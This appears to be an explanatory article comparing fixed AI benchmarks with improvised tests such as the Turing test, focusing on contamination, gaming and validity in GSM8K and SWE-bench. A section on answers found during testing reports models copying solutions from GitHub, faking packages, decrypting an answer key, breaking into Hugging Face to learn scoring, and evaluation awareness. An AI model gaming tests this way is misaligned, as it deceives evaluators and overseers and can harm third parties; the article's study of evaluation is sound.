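# Improvised tests and fixed benchmarks for judging advanced AI

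## What separates a fixed benchmark from an improvised test

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how dependably it does it, and what harm it might cause. Most published results come from fixed benchmarks. A *fixed benchmark* is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that its makers choose before testing and use unchanged for every system. In an *improvised test*, an evaluator makes up the questions for the occasion, often in response to the system's last answer. *Evaluator* here means whoever devises the questions, judges the answers, or both. Alan Turing proposed an improvised test in 1950, the imitation game. A programmer who spends an afternoon trying out a coding assistant before paying for it is also running one.

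People test the ability to fix software bugs in both ways. The best-known fixed version is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the makers of SWE-bench, an older and larger set. Each problem began as a real bug report on one of 12 open-source Python projects. In one problem, the function `kernS` in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when a user gave it the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The system under test receives the report and the project's code, and edits the files to fix the bug. A program then runs two groups of checks that are hidden from the system. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after, and detects damage to the rest of the code. The system gets credit only if every check passes. For the SymPy bug, the deciding check is a single line confirming that `kernS` returns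 the right expression.

Building SWE-bench Verified took a good deal of human judgement, all of it before any system was tested on it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate problems, three developers to each, and OpenAI dropped any problem that even one of the three marked as seriously unclear or unfairly scored. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the candidates for these and some other defects.

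Suppose an experienced engineer has an hour with the same system. She might start with the same crash, let the system repair it, and then ask for a second repair that leaves a shared piece of code unchanged. She might then bring a bug from her own company, hold back a detail to see whether the system asks for it, and drop an unproductive line of questioning. She would finish with perhaps a dozen observations and an opinion of the system. A colleague would have tested it differently, and neither of them could repeat their test exactly on the next system.

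### Four choices inside the contrast

The two tests differ in at least four respects, and a test designer can settle each one separately.

One difference is whether developers can know the questions in advance. A fixed benchmark can still be secret if its makers keep a *held-out set* of questions that neither the public nor developers see. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of small visual games without instructions. The benchmark has 25 public games and, according to *Schema* (2026), 55 more for tests that the organisers run and another 55 for a competition.

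Another difference is whether the questions depend on earlier answers. Even a long conversation can consist of preset questions. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as interactive only if what the system meets next depends partly on what it did before, and if that dependence matters to the judgement. The preset prompts in a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) don't meet this definition. One prompt for a meal-planning chatbot, "Hmmm … I was expecting some cheese in the ingredients", was written before the chatbot had proposed any ingredients. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive but not improvised, because each move changes the screen according to game rules that are the same for every player.

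Either a person or a rule can do the scoring. Rules are easy to apply and consistent, but they can be wrong in ways that any engineer would notice. One problem in the original SWE-bench concerned a setting that the software ignored. To pass, a system had to produce a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the system could not read. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic scoring also pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score and away from what they wanted to know.

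Last, tests differ in whether every system gets the same questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor types any prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, continues the conversation if they wish, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform picks the pair of models. Both models in a contest start from the same prompt, but the prompt changes from one contest to the next, and often the pair does too.

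Two tests with identical questions can still differ in their *test setup*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and budget the model is given, and this can change a score a lot. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the software that other developers had built around it. The international network advises keeping the scoring constant in every comparison, but letting the prompts vary when the aim is *elicitation*, the work of bringing out each model's best performance.

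The table places the coming cases on the four choices. Some entries simplify, since several of these tests changed over time.

| Case | Can developers know the questions in advance? | Do questions depend on earlier answers? | Who or what scores? | Same questions for every system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified | Yes | No | A program | Yes |
| Turing test (telling a machine from a person by conversation) | No | Yes | The interrogator | No |
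| Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Yes, once published | No | An answer key | Yes |
| Dynabench (questions that people write against a current model) | Not during writing; yes after release | Yes, during writing | Human labels, which other people check | Only after collection |
| Chatbot Arena | No | Yes, if the visitor continues | The visitor's vote | Only within a pair |
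| ARC-AGI-3 | Only the public games | Yes, by fixed rules | A program | Yes, within each set |
| Mathematicians as examiners | Mostly no | Rarely | A program or mathematicians | Usually |
| Red teams (people or programs trying to make a system fail or cause harm) | Usually no | Yes | People, sometimes a program | Usually no |

Only the Turing test and most red-teaming are wholly improvised. Dynabench starts with improvised questions but stores them as a dataset. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform that collects the questions over several rounds, with current models in the loop. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a procedure in which a paid contributor submits an example and sees the model's response, with a separate step for validating contributions.

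### The ways a result can mislead

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a system's training data. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Close copies can be harder to detect than exact ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that methods good at detecting verbatim overlap do worse on paraphrases.

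*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer can do this without leaked answers by having a model generate puzzles resembling those in a public benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened to the benchmark's two predecessors, "either incidentally or intentionally". One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to the format, but much weaker evidence of how much the exposure raised its score.

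A test is *saturated* when it no longer distinguishes between the best systems. This has happened with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises on which the top systems now score almost the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, adds a second condition, that the scores must also be near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Without it, a test on which the best systems all did equally badly would count as saturated. Saturation can be good news if the test was sound and systems have mastered the task.

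A test's soundness, or *validity*, is how well a result supports the claim that someone draws from it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered evidence of validity. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, may be measuring reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* because BBQ's accuracy rankings across 53 models resemble those from reasoning tests more closely than those from other bias tests. The correlation doesn't prove this on its own, partly because "bias" may cover several different things, but it's a reason to doubt that a high score means an unbiased model.

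*Reliability* is how consistently a result would recur with different questions, evaluators or occasions. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its expected accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. One model can be clearly ahead of another on the first measure while the difference on the second is too uncertain to say which is better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reliable benchmark can still be invalid. For example, BBQ could rank models identically every time and still be ranking them by reasoning rather than bias.

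*Evaluator variance* is the part of the spread in results that comes from who did the evaluating. In the Turing tests in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), undergraduates picked Meta's Llama 3.1, playing a humanlike persona, as the human in 45% of games, while paid online participants picked it in 65%. The judges may not explain the whole gap, because the instructions to the model differed slightly between the two groups, and so did the people it competed against. Statistical methods can divide such a spread among systems, raters and a remainder, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies one of them to AI models' scores.

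### The expected trade

Fixed questions allow exact comparison, but developers and their systems can learn them. Using fresh questions reduces this risk but makes the results depend on the evaluator's skill at finding a weak spot, the evaluator's taste in what counts as a good answer, and luck in which questions come up.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) argues that fixed inputs and single reference answers make standard comparison possible, but also lead to contamination and to systems that fit one benchmark too closely. Xuan and colleagues want more interactive testing, but still list comparability, aggregation and repeatability as real achievements of fixed benchmarks. For bug-fixing tests, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed sets for comparing methods and *dynamic benchmarks*, whose tasks people or programs replace or add to over time,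 for judging the newest models.

This is still a hypothesis, and the cases could contradict either half. Fresh questions may be easier to prepare for than they look. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean, since contamination includes overlap in meaning as well as exact copies. People also improvise in familiar ways. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed, and a developer can prepare a system for small talk without seeing any of the questions. A fixed set that stayed secret, meanwhile, might allow exact comparison and also be hard to learn. The hypothesis would be much weaker if secret fixed sets held up for years against determined developers, or if evaluators who improvised independently kept reaching the same verdict.

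### What a verdict is for

How much these differences matter depends on how people will use the result. The four common uses are ranking systems, tracking progress, finding failures and ruling out a danger.

Ranking AI systems requires testing them all under the same conditions, with questions hard enough to separate the leaders. A flawed question does limited harm to a ranking if every system loses the same point on it. Tracking progress requires a scale that keeps its meaning for years. Contamination is especially damaging for this purpose because rising scores may reflect exposure to the test rather than progress.

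Finding failures is far less demanding. One confirmed failure is a result no matter who found it or how odd the question was, and differences between evaluators help because different people find different faults. Ruling out a danger is the hardest of the four, since finding nothing counts as evidence only if the search was good. An evaluator who had tried only the weakest setup on GPT-4 would have reported 2.7% for a model that could reach 28.3% with a better one.

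SWE-bench served more than one of these purposes. Developers competed on its leaderboard, while OpenAI used it as one of several checks on whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. For the leaderboard, impossible problems were mostly a nuisance. For the danger check they were a serious fault, because they made models look less able than they were. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the repaired one. (Some of the rise may reflect an easier mix of problems, though OpenAI also found improvement among problems of similar difficulty.)

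NIST gives fixed and improvised tests different purposes. Its evaluation plan uses preset prompts to confirm claimed capabilities, red teams to stress-test a system, and ordinary users to find out how people engage with it in regular use. In a separate notice on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

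Its 2025 pilot compared the three kinds of testing by scoring applications for risk out of ten, with higher scores worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 with preset prompts, 2.88 with red teamers and 2.36 with ordinary users. A meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80, with the 6.30 based on eight prompts, including the one about the cheese. Preset prompts made the travel planner look safer than human testers found it, and the meal planner look riskier. Part of each gap could come from the questionnaires that only human testers filled in, but the pattern holds for these two applications on the annotators' labels alone. A third application, which had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, did worst with ordinary users, at 4.29. In the results that NIST published, each application's overall score equals the highest of its three, so it came from red teamers for the travel planner,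 preset prompts for the meal planner and ordinary users for the television application.

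## Two fixed benchmarks examined for leaked answers: GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified

If an AI system has learned the questions in a public benchmark, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI, tested for this with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week. By June 2024 developers were reporting scores above 95% for their best models, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of that came from memory rather than arithmetic.

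### A second set of school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI commissioned the new set, GSM1k. Paid writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality check. The team dropped another 170 to make the answers similar in size to those in GSM8K, because language models tend to do worse with large numbers. The final set has 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000 in total.

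The comparison depends on GSM8K and GSM1k being equally hard. Fourteen people who had written none of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Another group saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%. The team also tested two older models whose training data predated GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets. This check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

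Zhang and colleagues ran each model with two prompts. The standard prompt began with worked examples from GSM8K, and the second used worked examples from elsewhere. The table shows six of their results. Drops are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
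| Math-Shepherd (a version of Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Several model families, especially Phi and Mistral, dropped at nearly every size. But Phi-3-medium's drop disappeared with the second prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's appeared almost entirely with that prompt, so a drop of three or four points for a single model is weak evidence. Math-Shepherd's 7-point drop is stronger evidence because it appeared with both prompts.

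The frontier models may have held up because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or because the models had seen the problems but were good enough at arithmetic for it not to matter. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they're right, a matched set measures how much exposure raised a score but not whether exposure happened, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to believe the score.

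Zhang and colleagues also looked for traces of exposure directly. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, so one that has trained on GSM8K should find its wording unusually predictable. For a problem of $c$ characters made up of pieces $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before piece $i$. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Models that found GSM8K more predictable tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (on a scale where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly).

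That link is loose. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest values, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd predicted the text fairly poorly, but its score still dropped by 7 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward system used to train it had passed on GSM8K's lines of reasoning without the problems themselves. Developers could also have overfitted by collecting practice data in the style of GSM8K, or by keeping whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either would be gaming, whether deliberate or not, and could happen without leaked answers. The Llemma models' published training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores barely dropped.

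### How imperfect matching produces a gap

Scores can also drop without memorisation if the new questions are slightly harder in some way that nobody measured. Zhang and colleagues say that the two sets are highly similar but not identical, and that their count of solution steps is a rough guide to difficulty. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls GSM1k a "commissioned twin" and says the comparison is only as good as the matching is complete.

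Even careful matching can go wrong. For example, imagine you have a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand, their results will match those of the trick coins perfectly. But if you flip those fair coins again, they will land heads about half the time.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, use this comparison to explain why image classifiers scored 11.7 percentage points lower on a rebuilt version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers who rebuilt it had asked about ten people per photograph whether the label fitted, then chosen new photographs with ratings similar to the old ones. The new photographs came from a pool of generally lower quality, so a high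 rating there was more often due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people per photograph and found that the labels fitted the new set less clearly, with an average of 80.7% of people agreeing with the label, against 85.2% for the original. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

GSM1k probably suffers less from this problem. Its step counts were noisy, but its last filter used the size of the answer, which can be read off exactly. Human solving times, though from only 14 people, suggest that the new problems were slightly easier, which would hide part of a drop. The best evidence against a simple difference in difficulty comes from comparing models of similar strength. Claude 3 Opus and Math-Shepherd scored within three points of each other on GSM8K, so harder questions should have lowered both scores. Yet with both prompts, Math-Shepherd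 scored more than 7 points lower on GSM1k, while Claude scored slightly higher.

Few benchmarks have a counterpart like GSM1k, as Braun points out, and even GSM1k is useful only for a limited time. The GSM1k team kept its problems private, but had to send them to the companies whose models it tested. It also promised to publish them all by June 2025, because it expected that school arithmetic would by then be too easy to tell new models apart.

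### Hidden tests and a remembered parameter

Nobody commissioned a matching set of new tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which would have been much harder than for GSM8K. Its 500 tasks come from real fixes to open-source projects, and the programmers wrote most of the hidden tests to check their own work. They knew what their fix looked like and had no reason to write tests that would accept a different one.

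By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of these problems, according to the audit, which OpenAI published in February 2026.

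That percentage of the 138 comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Since OpenAI picked the problems that o3 kept failing, the rest probably have fewer flaws. Still, a system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time.

Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. A correct solution with a different function name would fail before the tests had checked anything. Other tests were too wide. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only the third.

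A model can pass tests like these if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a task involving the web framework Django, required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It reasoned that the code it was given might predate the parameter, added the parameter, and remarked that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1.

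GPT-5.2 had evidently learned Django's release notes, but this doesn't prove that it had memorised the benchmark, since a human developer who followed Django closely might also have known the name. Someone given only the task would have had to guess it, so GPT-5.2 earned the point partly through recall of Django's history.

The flawed test and the leaked answer are separate faults that need separate remedies. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a new task can have weak tests, and that a well-tested task can have its solution in the training data. In the Django task, each fault made the other worse. GPT-5.2 passed because it remembered the answer, which had little to do with repairing code, but without that memory it would probably have failed unfairly.

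### Questioning the other laboratories' models

OpenAI couldn't inspect its competitors' training data, so it had GPT-5 question their models. For every task, GPT-5 received the task's number, its description, the original fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details that only prior exposure would explain, and it could change its approach after each reply. A second model graded how much the target had revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI later published. The targets were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2.

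Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, produced the bug description and the exact fix to a rule for checking usernames, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a fix to the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a snippet of its description. The evidence against a fixed benchmark therefore came partly from an improvised test with an AI model as the evaluator.

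OpenAI published examples of such exposure but no rate, so its audit doesn't show how common the exposure was. OpenAI also reported that models did better on problems they had seen, but not by how much.

One way to measure leakage is to give a model a bug report without the code and ask which files the repair changed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an early result of this kind, in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on tasks from outside it. The difference suggests leakage, but it may have other causes, because the outside tasks came from other projects and OpenAI had selected the tasks in the Verified set for clear bug reports.

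Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, redid the comparison with closer matching, pairing each benchmark task with another repair from the same project, of similar size and date. They also removed every pair in which either bug report named the file, which eliminated about half the pairs. On the remaining 100, GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses 71% of the time for benchmark tasks and 61% for the others. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 64% and 57%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is −3 to +23 for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap and −7 to +21 for DeepSeek's 7-point gap, so both are compatible with no difference. The comparison repairs were also public, so the models may have trained on those too, which would shrink the gap. Exposure to SWE-bench Verified is well established, but its effect on the scores is still largely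 unmeasured.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer set from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, with longer repairs and fuller, human-written instructions. Using its interrogation method, OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete repair from memory.

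The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The gap between the low early scores and the roughly 75% scored on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure how much the older benchmark had leaked, because the SWE-bench Pro tasks were harder as well as newer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that a difference between two such scores can't isolate memorisation.

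People were already finding faults in SWE-bench Pro's grading. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a response to OpenAI's February recommendation, an individual audited the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. In May, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported an audit by Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark to promote. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and used a language model to judge the solutions. Based on its judgments, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The sample was small, and neither the language model nor Datacurve was fully neutral.

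OpenAI's own July audit reached a similar conclusion. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher then decided which were broken. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, panels of five engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

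Overly strict tests make systems look worse than they are, while loose tests and leaked repairs make them look better. A reader who knows only that a model scored 80.3% can't correct for these errors.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI to repair the set. The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, more than half by fixing grading scripts or the software around them. When they rewrote an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Even the 51 hardest tasks no longer separate the top four systems, so the repaired benchmark was close to saturated when it was released, though it still separates cheaper models.

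Dan and colleagues can't rule out memorisation, because every repair in the set was public before the models they tested came out. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has screened such benchmarks for problems that its model seemed to have memorised and left those out of its headline scores. For its own coding tasks, *SWE Atlas* instead compared successful solutions with the originals and found much less overlap than copying from memory would produce. This is evidence against recited repairs, but the comparison would not have detected GPT-5.2's recall in the Django task, where the model needed to remember only one name.

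### Answers that systems find during the test

A system with tools doesn't need to have memorised an answer if it can look it up during the test. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate route from training. A third route is a fault in the test setup that exposes the answer to the system. In August 2026 they ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks. In 35 of the searches, the first ten results included a page about the task, and seven searches led directly to the solution.

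The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the original repair from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to about 16% of the benchmark, a larger effect than anyone has shown for memorisation.

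Closing the network led some systems to cheat in other ways. When they couldn't download a software package their repair needed, a few built a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. These repairs passed as long as grading took place on the same virtual machine, but failed once the team moved each one to a clean copy.

Claude Opus 4.6 went further on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes in general terms how the model recognised that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answers. Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. It is a bigger problem in safety testing, where a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

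Anthropic's change log for the model lists 11 problems that the system solved by unintended means when several copies of it worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The system still got eight right, so Anthropic lowered the score only from 86.81% to 86.57%. As with the copied repairs on SWE-bench Pro, the system could have reached most of the answers it took from elsewhere on its own. The leaks are more worrying for future benchmarks, because encrypting an answer key had seemed a reasonable precaution.

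In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### What outsiders could check

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI and the others discussed here could make such judgements because the tasks are public. The individual who audited SWE-bench Pro had no special access to it, and reported the problems to its maintainers but got no reply. OpenAI later gave a higher figure than the auditor's for the same 731 tasks, and anyone can go through those tasks again to see which figure is more accurate. While GSM1k was private, readers could check only 50 sample problems and had to take the team's word for the other 1,155.

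It also mattered that the tasks stayed the same from year to year. OpenAI could run o3 64 times on each problem and give engineers the ones it kept failing. Some faults came to light only when models became good enough to write sensible solutions that the tests rejected. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the instructions led systems to report the name of a Mac application as `Sample.app`, while the hidden test required `Sample`. No system that Dan and colleagues tried passed with the original wording. When they added a clause about the missing suffix and reran the task, all five systems solved it.

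## The Turing test: how the result changes with the interrogator and the rules

In a Turing test, the interrogator makes up the questions during the conversation, so they can't leak beforehand. But the results depend on the interrogators and the rules. Recent experiments have varied who asks the questions, how long the conversation lasts, and which people the machine competes against. OpenAI's GPT-4 models have been judged human in 3% to 84% of verdicts, depending on their instructions and the judges.

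### Turing's game and the early contests

Turing described the game in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants, a man who pretends to be a woman and a woman who tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, but he gave no list of questions for the interrogator to use.

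Free questioning mattered to Turing because it allowed follow-ups. He compared the game to an oral examination. As Rathi, Bergen and Jones recall in *Judging the Judges* (2025), such an examination is meant to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In one of Turing's examples, a memorised answer to the first question would not help with the next. The interrogator asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the poet has to explain why nobody wants to be compared to one.

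Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some organisers later treated this as a 30% pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing was predicting a result, not setting a standard. They add that Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its English. If so, the character was a form of gaming, since it raised the score without making the program better at conversation.

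The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges but never awarded it. Some researchers, frustrated with tricks like Goostman's, proposed replacing the Turing test with a fixed set of questions, the Winograd Schema Challenge.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a character to play

The most widely reported modern version is in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in May 2026, a year after their preprint. The interrogator used a split screen to talk to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Together they played 1,023 games.

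Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, played under two prompts. The basic prompt explained that the model was in a Turing test. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | Prompt | Picked as the human |
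|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA (a chatbot from the 1960s) | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. This counts as elicitation if the claim is that the model can pass as a person, because the persona brings out an ability the model has, but as gaming if the claim is that the model is intelligent, because the persona raises the score for much the same reason that Goostman's did. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

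The result also depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen set it at 50%, the score of a machine that nobody could tell from a person. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36%, which falls short of that mark but would have beaten Goostman and passed under the 2014 organisers' rule.

A score of 73% is strange if the test measures whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person. Interrogators who saw no difference between the contestants would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human half the time. The actual interrogators picked it far more often, so they must have noticed real differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. An interrogator who learned to interpret those differences the opposite way could have caught GPT-4.5 most of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that any machine score above 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment.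 That seems too strong, since a machine could fit people's idea of a typical stranger better than many actual strangers do.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Rahimov and colleagues think the interrogators did badly on this check, because they were wrong about a very primitive program in 23% of games. In the worst case, all the errors came from interrogators who guessed at random, which would mean that 46% of the games were decided by guessing. Guessing on that scale would pull every system's score towards 50%. It would make weak systems look better than they are, but it couldn't push a system above 50%, so careless interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. A result close to 50% is harder to trust, because careless interrogators would produce one by themselves.

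### Students against paid participants

LLaMA-3.1's scores of 45% with students and 65% with paid participants, mentioned earlier, come from 49 wins in 108 games and 90 wins in 139. If the games were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{108} + \frac{0.647 \times 0.353}{139}} \approx 0.063,$$

so the gap of 19 points is about three standard errors, too large to put down to luck. It's also about as large as the effect of giving LLaMA a persona in the first place, which was 18 points. And it changes the conclusion. Judged by students alone, LLaMA narrowly misses 50%, while the Prolific participants preferred it to real people by a wide margin.

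The games weren't fully independent. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human contestant, so one gullible interrogator or unconvincing human could affect several results. This probably doesn't change much for LLaMA, because both groups had fewer LLaMA games than participants. A more serious problem is that each group also supplied its own human contestants. Researchers at UC San Diego suggest that students did better because they shared common ground, such as details of campus life. A student could ask about a local place and another student could answer, which would help even if students were no better than anyone else at recognising a machine.

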